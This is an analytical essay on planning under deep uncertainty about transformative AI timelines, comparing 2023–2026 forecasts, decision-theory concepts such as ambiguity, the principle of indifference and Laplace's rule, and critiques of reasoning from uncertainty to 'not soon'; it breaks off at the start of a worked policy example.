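# Deciding under deep uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, without presuming that nothing changes

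## What is unknown about the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. Serious forecasts run from next year to the next century, and many individual forecasters assign probability across almost as wide a range. Governments, companies and people choosing careers have to plan anyway, and a common response is to carry on as before. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for such cases. Carrying on is the right choice under some of these rules, given conditions that people rarely state.

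### Arrival of what?

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. His *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defines it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind if it changed the world enough.

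It has never been very clear how much AI must change the world to count as transformative. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares the definitions then in use and also finds it far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. Forecasters have since quantified the change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, but they have not all chosen the same numbers.

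A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated threshold. It should be a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote a single year. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people do with their minds, and the date depends heavily on which stage of AGI the forecaster means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, separates three stages. In the first, a capable system exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, it spreads into ordinary products and work. In the third, productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states measurably shift.

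The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories began adopting electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. The gaps can also be short, because software spreads over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own rollout. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

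Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds the point of no return, a threshold after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. It might not show up in the statistics on the day it is crossed.

For planning, the useful threshold is the point past which today's plans would probably no longer work. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. Ord grants that this definition is loose, but argues that loose terms can still be useful. He compares the threshold to the edge of a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can sensibly prepare for even though they cannot name the exact step at which they will enter it.

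### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord's median estimate for reaching that threshold is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that the threshold is reached sooner and a 10% chance that it is reached later.

People with reputations for firm views also have broad distributions. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect early arrival. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. His median of 2030 conveys little of this spread on its own.

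In August, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published forecasts for a narrower threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding.

Larger groups have also answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates that a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) gave in April and May of 2026. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, questioned 2,778 of them in October 2023.

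| Forecast | Threshold | Even odds by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned; doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, as Ord reports | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030 |
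| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 at all | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
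| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

The expert panel's middle date of 2050 assumes that, at some time before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians do not strictly multiply. The chance therefore reaches 50% in the later 2050s rather than in 2050, and there is about a 20% chance that this doesn't happen this century.

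The two dates from the researchers' survey are odder, because respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the gap, but both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

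Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks asked people to assume no major disruption to science. Smaller changes in wording also made a large difference. Respondents who were asked when machines would be 50% likely to be able to do every task put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Answers that depend this much on wording are still evidence, but they should not be treated as measurements of settled beliefs.

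All the forecasts in the table predate November 2026, when several forecasters revised theirs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

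Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI with the breadth of human cognition in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

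Researchers disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is still 2040. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate over runaway AI improvement is about the right subject. He had earlier published a guest essay by Ramez Naam arguing that such improvement is not imminent.

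*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) records revisions of this size throughout the year. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was early 2032 in January, mid-2030 in April and January 2030 in August. Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025, then earlier again. Most recent revisions have been towards earlier dates, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress over 18 months.

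Differing definitions explain only some of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed even though they were answering the same question about the same threshold.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Economists call this *risk*. When the odds are unknown too, they call it *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921.

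Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A player picks an urn, names a colour, draws one ball and wins £100 if the colour matches.

Decision theorists describe such a problem with four terms. An *act* is something the player can choose, such as betting on red from the undisclosed urn. A *state* is a way the world may turn out, here the colour of the ball that would come out of each urn. A *payoff* is the value of an act in a state, £100 or nothing. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before further evidence comes in. Given a prior *p*, the expected payoff of an act *a* is the sum, over all states *s*, of the probability of the state times the payoff of the act in it:

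E(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

A bet on either colour from the 50–50 urn has an expected payoff of £50.

Many people would rather bet on the 50–50 urn than on the undisclosed one, whether the winning colour is red or black. Suppose such a person has a single prior, with probability *q* of drawing red from the undisclosed urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn for a bet on red implies that *q* is less than one half, and preferring it for a bet on black implies that *q* is more than one half. Both cannot be true, so these people are not maximising expected payoff under one prior.

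Some theorists call this a mistake, because a player with no reason to favour either colour should set *q* at one half and find the urns equally good. Others think the player is responding sensibly to missing information. They hold that a *credal set* describes the player's beliefs accurately. This is a set of priors, one for every value of *q* that the evidence allows. In Ellsberg's example, those values run from 0 to 1.

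The arrival of transformative AI can be treated as a problem of risk or of ambiguity, and a broad timeline does not by itself make it ambiguous. Ord's distribution is very wide, but it is a single distribution, so he is treating the problem as one of risk when he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. He also thinks one could do a lot worse than blend several experts' distributions into one. Equal weights on Erdil's 20% and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo would give 35%. The alternative is to consider every probability from 20% to 50% when making the decision. Someone who does that may choose differently from someone who uses 35%, even though both rely on the same two experts.

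The revisions of 2026 give some support to the refusal. A forecaster who assigns an event a probability below 4% and sees credible evidence of it within three months may have been unlucky, but more likely the probability came from a model that nobody should have fully trusted. Still, we know more about AI than about the urn. Trends in computing power and investment provide information about AI, so the credal set for a question like "before 2029?" need not stretch from 0 to 1.

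*Deep uncertainty* is a term from policy analysis for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to results, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. AI timelines qualify because the model is in doubt as well as the probabilities. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing AI research with a fixed stock of computing hardware set off improvements that feed on one another through many orders of magnitude before they stall. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this possibility much credence over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

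### Two things called the status quo

A player who dislikes Ellsberg's game can decline to bet and go home with the same money whatever the colour of the ball. In the notation above, *u*(decline, *s*) is the same for every state *s*. Doing nothing probably feels like a safe response to ignorance largely because of cases like this, in which the unknown outcome doesn't affect a person who does nothing.

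With AI, however, the payoff of carrying on as before varies with the state of the world, just as the payoff of any other act does. "The status quo" can mean the policy now in force, which stays in place if nobody decides anything, or it can mean the present condition of the world. Keeping the policy preserves that condition only if nothing else is changing. For example, a school may set unsupervised essays and leave its rules alone after its pupils acquire language models. The policy is the same, but the grades now measure something different, and the school would have to change its rules to keep the meaning of the grades the same.

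In this report, the *status quo option* is the course of action that continues by default, and *stasis* is the assumption that the world, and in particular AI's effect on it, will not change much within the planning period. A cautious official may want the status quo option without believing in stasis. The official confuses the two when defending the option with reasons that hold only under stasis, for example that a five-yearly review of the rules on AI has always been frequent enough.

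The shortest timelines are forecasts of what happens if policy does not change. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and their August figures were conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimates in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that absent any slowing down there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. These numbers may seem much too high, but they are estimates of where continuing current policy leads, and anyone who sets them aside needs a lower estimate of the same thing.

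The world would also keep changing before a late arrival. Ord points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, there will probably be different people in power, different core technologies and perhaps different leading companies, and weaker AI systems will have been changing employment and public opinion for years.

None of this proves that the present policy is wrong. There can be good reasons to wait, since change costs money, some changes are hard to undo, and better evidence may be coming. Sarma and colleagues would tie new measures to observable triggers, though Ord warns that the uncertainty is unlikely to clear before transformative AI arrives. But people often go from "nobody knows" to "carry on as before" without weighing these reasons. They may come to treat an unknown date as a distant one. They may use a rule for choosing without known probabilities that favours whatever is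 already in place. Or they may demand proof only from those who want a change. When the evidence does not settle the date, why do people conclude that they should carry on, and are they right to?

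## How "nobody knows" turns into "not soon"

Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive doesn't make any date unlikely, so the claim that it probably won't arrive soon needs its own evidence. A well-known exchange in 2023 dealt with the step from "nobody knows" to "probably not". It was about the dangers of AI, but the same arguments turn up in discussions of timelines.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

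In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", kept fairly safe by American power and without truly radical technological change. In his view, AI is about to bring such change. Nobody in the early days of printing foresaw what the press would do, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow, so Cowen concludes that nobody can foresee the medium- or long-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly improbable, including the one in which AI kills everybody. He also warns that people who argue for long enough about an unknown future will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments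 by which a society copes.

Cowen did expect AI to upset most people's lives, and he supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. He wanted America to press ahead, partly because he thought the old stability was ending anyway and there was "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He also thought that cheap intelligence would bring immense benefits and might help against other existential risks, that America was in the lead, and that there was no prospect of an international agreement to slow down.

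These further reasons are predictions, and they conflict with the agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, then Cowen cannot foresee that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, yet he expects it to. His description of extinction as a "distant possibility" has a similar problem. "Distant" can mean that we cannot see how an outcome would come about, or that it is improbable. Cowen's history of printing and fossil fuels supports the first meaning, but only the second would justify worrying less.

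### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. Alexander said that people had reasoned about AI timelines in this way for years, and that when one has no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". He quoted Cowen at length but left out the passage about stasis, and the omission makes Cowen sound more complacent than he was. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought it more likely than not that things would be fine, but he objected to inferring this from uncertainty. He could not find a strong version of the inference, so he tried out three versions.

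One version appeals to base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence we should keep the probability very low. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No starship has ever come before, so there is no base rate for what happens next. One can always construct a substitute. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one in the human family, and Alexander says that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. (It is far from settled that the successors were to blame, but he needs only a rival comparison that isn't absurd.)

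Base rates are still useful. A reader of a related essay, *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023), gave a better version of the argument: companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI useful, and nearly all technologies made for profit have turned out between tolerable and very good. This argument has merit, but it relies on evidence about how companies behave, so anyone who makes it is no longer radically agnostic.

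Another version of this mistake is to count possibilities as if they were all equally likely. Someone might list a hundred ways the future could go, only one of which is extinction, and conclude that the probability of extinction is about 1%. Likewise, Alexander's starship might carry missionaries, scientists, or traders who want to buy uranium, and adding more such possibilities to the list would make an attack seem less and less likely. Listing scenarios doesn't make them equally likely, and the same applies to dates. Transformative AI might arrive in any of a great many years, but that doesn't make each year equally improbable.

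A more defensible version of this argument is that some outcomes require a chain of events, and doubt about any link lowers the probability of the whole. Another of Langosco's readers pointed out that to be 90% sure of a catastrophe that takes four steps, one must be about 97% sure of each step, given the ones before it. Langosco accepted the arithmetic but argued that uncertainty favours optimism only where success is the default, as in modern aviation, where a crash usually takes several independent failures. A new computer program usually fails on its first run, so an engineer's admission that they don't understand it gives no grounds for hope. The same problem affects forecasts of dates. Transformative AI by 2031 may require that investment continues, that chips and electricity keep up and that no government steps in, so doubts about each of these lower its probability. But its absence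 in 2031 also requires every current line of research to fall short. Anyone who counts only the requirements for its arrival will get a late date.

The last version is that we must treat a claim's probability as zero if nobody can prove it. Alexander's example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus passed between people. Nobody had studied the matter, so there was also no evidence that it didn't. A court or regulator may need a rule for which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question, but that rule determines what the institution does without changing the claim's probability.

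### Why ignorance does not supply a number

Astral Codex Ten also proposes a remedy. A person who is asked "are bloxors greeblic?" and has never seen either word should answer 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and should say what it is. This applies the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

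Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI uses the principle of indifference to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. It will either arrive by 2031 or not, so the probability that it does is one half. Now suppose the same person assumes that it will arrive within the next ten decades and estimates which one. Each decade gets one tenth, including the coming one. But the coming decade includes all the years up to 2031, so it can't have a lower probability than that period of about five years. Adding an eleventh option, "later or never", makes the contradiction worse by lowering the coming decade's probability to one eleventh.

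Sticking to yes-or-no questions does not help. If arrival by 2031 and arrival by 2041 each have a probability of one half, there is no chance of arrival in the ten years between.

This problem doesn't arise for bloxors, because we know nothing about how the claim about them relates to any other claim. We do know how claims about dates relate: an arrival by 2031 is also an arrival by 2041. Alexander is right that a figure below 50% needs an argument beyond "it's all very uncertain", but 50% needs one too, because it depends on a choice to divide the future into two possibilities. He had already rejected treating a hundred scenarios as equally likely, and the same objection applies to treating two that way.

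Ignorance therefore doesn't determine a probability until someone has divided up the possibilities, and it gives no reason to prefer one division over another. People often arrive at "not soon" by dividing the future into many equally likely decades or centuries, without stating or defending that choice. One response is to look for evidence that favours a particular division. Another is to use a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, instead of a single probability, though this also raises questions when the event has never been observed.

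### Is there a burden of proof?

People who divide history into centuries will find it astonishing that anything decisive should happen in their own. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asked whether this and similar reactions justify a heavy burden of proof. He suggested that when a claim feels "too wild", the feeling usually reflects some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it improbable. For example, almost no startups become Google, so a founder who promises to build the next Google starts with a low probability of success and needs evidence strong enough to overcome it.

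Karnofsky wanted to defend the claim that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. By transformative AI he meant systems that can automate essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology. He also gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another.

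The number of centuries is strong evidence against the claim that ours is the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between one chance in 1,000 and one in 100,000 of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that ours is not a randomly chosen century. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. If civilisation is likely to spread through the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that the spread begins in any given one of them is about one in 1,000.

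By his own account this still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold, which he fills with further signs that the present is unusual. A sceptic can object that people in many periods could have listed reasons why theirs was special. I think the better objection is to the starting point, which treats every century as equally likely to be the most important. This applies the principle of indifference to centuries, which are only one of many ways to divide time. Transformative AI could also arrive in 2035 without making this the most important century there will ever be, so a tiny probability that this century is the most important is little evidence about whether AI will arrive then.

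Economic growth gives more solid grounds for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might imply growth of 100% a year or more. If that were coming, we might expect growth to be rising already. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable view and says it makes him especially sceptical of dates before 2036. But he replies that growth has accelerated over most of economic history, and one projection of that long trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

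The projection is a weak basis for a date. Researchers disagree about whether the old data show one continuous acceleration or several separate eras, each faster than the last. The model behind it cannot fully account for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. It also assumes that growth produces more growth, but richer people have tended to have fewer children, which could limit this feedback until machines replace workers. The long record does weaken the assumption that growth must stay at a few per cent, but it does not show when that would change.

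Some sceptics admit they cannot fault the arguments but still want to wait until a mature field of experts agrees. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky has some sympathy with them, agreeing that the discussion was small and insular and that no field of experts was devoted to the question. He doubts that AI researchers could fill the gap alone, much as one would not rely only on oil companies to forecast climate change. But he argues that there may not be time to wait for a consensus, and that a claim will attract better criticism as it becomes better known. He adds that people who always insist on consensus will never be among the first to notice something important.

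Two of these replies concern the harm from acting late and could be sound even if early arrival were unlikely, so they are reasons to prepare but not to revise the forecast date. The point about criticism does concern evidence, but it would justify publicising almost any unrefuted idea. Since he wrote, standing panels have begun to forecast AI regularly. Their members disagree by decades, so a sceptic waiting for a consensus may have to wait until transformative AI arrives.

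In 2022 Karnofsky emailed his case to Cowen, who posted it on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky explained that the outside views were mainly meant to rebut the idea of a giant burden of proof. He then asked how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI this century far below one third, and Cowen gave him the last word. That is a fair question for anyone who says "not soon", but one third also needs support. Karnofsky based his estimate on surveys and on estimates of how much computing it would take to match a brain.

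### The arithmetic of "it has not happened yet"

AI became a field of research at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and 70 years later nobody has built AGI. Many people conclude from this that AGI is still a long way off. How well does the 70-year record support that conclusion?

Dividing successes by attempts gives 0/70, or no chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that this method would rule out every technology that does not yet exist. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this problem by, in effect, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(*n* + 2).

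To look further ahead, multiply the chances of continued failure. The next year fails with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the year after with probability (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance that all of the next *m* years fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of arrival within those *m* years is what remains:

P(arrival within *m* years) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

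With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10 this gives 10/81, so someone who knew only that researchers had been failing for 70 years would put the chance of success in the next ten years at about 12%.

Laplace's rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. This is the principle of indifference again, and it has strange results. Davidson points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that the rule would have had the researchers at Dartmouth give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in two-year periods would have made the ten-year figure 83%, and counting in months would have made it 99%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If an event has not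 occurred in *n* years, its chance of occurring in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is 12.5% for the ten years after 70 years without AGI. After 70 years, the choice between months and years hardly matters. The original rule's excessive optimism about the first year matters more, because it still inflates the 12% that the rule gives for the same ten years.

Davidson corrected for this in a 2021 Open Philanthropy study. He replaced Laplace's 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of serious effort would succeed. If this is 1/*N*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures falls to 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of arrival within *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). These formulas use his preferred value for a further setting, which controls how fast failures lower the chance of success. Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. Davidson's central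 choice for the first-trial probability was 1/300, which gives a chance of 10/379, or about 2.6%, for the next ten years.

| First-trial probability | Years of effort to even odds, as judged in 1956 | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
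| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

In the row for 1/300, 70 years of failure have lowered the annual chance only to 1/370. Almost all of the pessimism comes from the starting assumption that the project would probably take three centuries. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away, and that anyone who gets a very low figure from this method must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. A person who points to the 70 years may well have such an expectation, but they need other grounds for it, because the 70 years provide little support.

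Davidson based his choice on four comparisons. In his list of eleven ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, the median time taken was 75 years. He discounted this evidence because he had picked successes. He also looked at how often a technology transforms work and society, how many such technologies to expect from fields now trying to build them, and how often mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures, which was about one in 170 a year. He thought all four arguments fairly weak. He preferred a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and said a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Varying the choice within that range is enough to move the probability for the next ten years from about 1% to about 6%.

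Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. If research brings AGI closer, a year in which the field doubles in size should count for more than a year in which it barely grows. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt at AGI, and then did the same for the computing power used for the largest AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because research and computing power were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. The estimate for computing power depended on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion by then. Averaging over the methods, and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036,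 with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Critics have objected that research is nothing like a series of coin tosses, because each year builds on the last. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These models gave much lower chances in the early decades, but their later estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does.

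A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now makes them too low, and his estimate of 8% by 2036 is out of date as a forecast after the revisions of November 2026. His analysis of how little we can conclude from a run of failures is still useful.

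### Have forecasters always been too excited?

Another argument for a late date is that AI researchers have promised thinking machines before, and today's forecasters are exaggerating in the same way. Karnofsky answers that there was really only one such wave, from 1956 to about 1973. Few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow purposes. But one wave is enough to show that leading researchers can be badly wrong about their own field. Karnofsky relied on a historical review whose author was not confident that he would have seen through the optimism at the time, even with a good critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, explaining what was wrong with it.

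Recent forecasts allow a more direct test. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and himself.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
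| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
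| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done well. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July, their preliminary figure was 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%.

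These results are weaker evidence than the long table suggests, because the misses are not independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often split the difference between the two trends, and other forecasters who did the same would have underestimated progress on nearly every measure. Eighteen months is also a short period, and a high score on a mathematics test does not mean that transformative AI has arrived. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

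Even so, if forecasters generally exaggerated, their errors should have run in the opposite direction. Whether "they always say that" is a good reason to make today's dates later depends on who "they" are. There is some support for making that adjustment to dates from company leaders and *AI 2027*. For superforecasters and most researchers, the recent errors suggest moving the dates earlier.

### The same mistake in a hurry

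People can also use uncertainty as a reason to rush. They can argue that since nobody knows when AGI will come, it might come at any moment, and therefore we must invest, deregulate, or hand control to whoever is in the lead. This reasoning has the same gap as the reasoning that ends in "not soon", because "it might come soon" can be true whether the probability is 1% or 60%.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the AI industry profits from this gap. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. What he calls *deep hype* promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so almost nothing can refute it yet. In his account, promoters describe AGI as both near enough to justify quick investment and light regulation and far enough away that nobody has to answer for its absence. In September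 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of catastrophe can also help the industry, by casting AI's builders as its natural guardians and drawing attention away from bias, energy use and lost jobs.

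Belsunces Gonçalves draws his evidence from public statements and documents by leading figures in the industry. It is good evidence that vague dates are convenient for people who are raising money, but it cannot show that the dates are wrong, since a forecast may suit the person who makes it and still be accurate. He also begins by reporting that researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible, but later states that it "is not technically feasible", which his evidence does not support. This treats an unproved claim as a false one, which is the third of the errors that Alexander found in the case for calm.

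His complaint about promises that nobody can check is a good one, and it suggests testing whether a forecast can be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because it gave numbers with dates, and they found that their forecasts had been too fast. "A few thousand days" can't be graded this way unless the speaker also says how many thousand, how likely it is, and what would count as superintelligence.

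## A worked decision, and three tests for a hidden default

Suppose a country's labour ministry must decide this year whether to build a system that could quickly pay income support to millions of people who lose their jobs to AI. The present system copes with ordinary recessions and will stay in place if the ministry decides nothing. The ministry can keep it (*Wait*) or build the new one (*Prepare*). Transformative AI will arrive either within five years (*Early*) or after that, if at all (*Late*).

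| Act | Payoff in Early | Payoff in Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 |
| Prepare | −20 | −10 |

These illustrative numbers measure losses, so the best possible payoff is 0. A ministry that has not prepared loses 100 if AI arrives early. Preparing costs 10 in either state, and in Early the ministry still suffers another 10 of damage. In Late the ministry has wasted its 10, because it would have had time to build a better system nearer the date. For simplicity, the example leaves out the option of waiting a year and looking again.

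Wait is the status quo option, but it leaves things much as they are only in the Late case. Someone who assumes that nothing will change is in effect reading only the right-hand column, where Wait is clearly better.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability of Early. The expected payoffs are:

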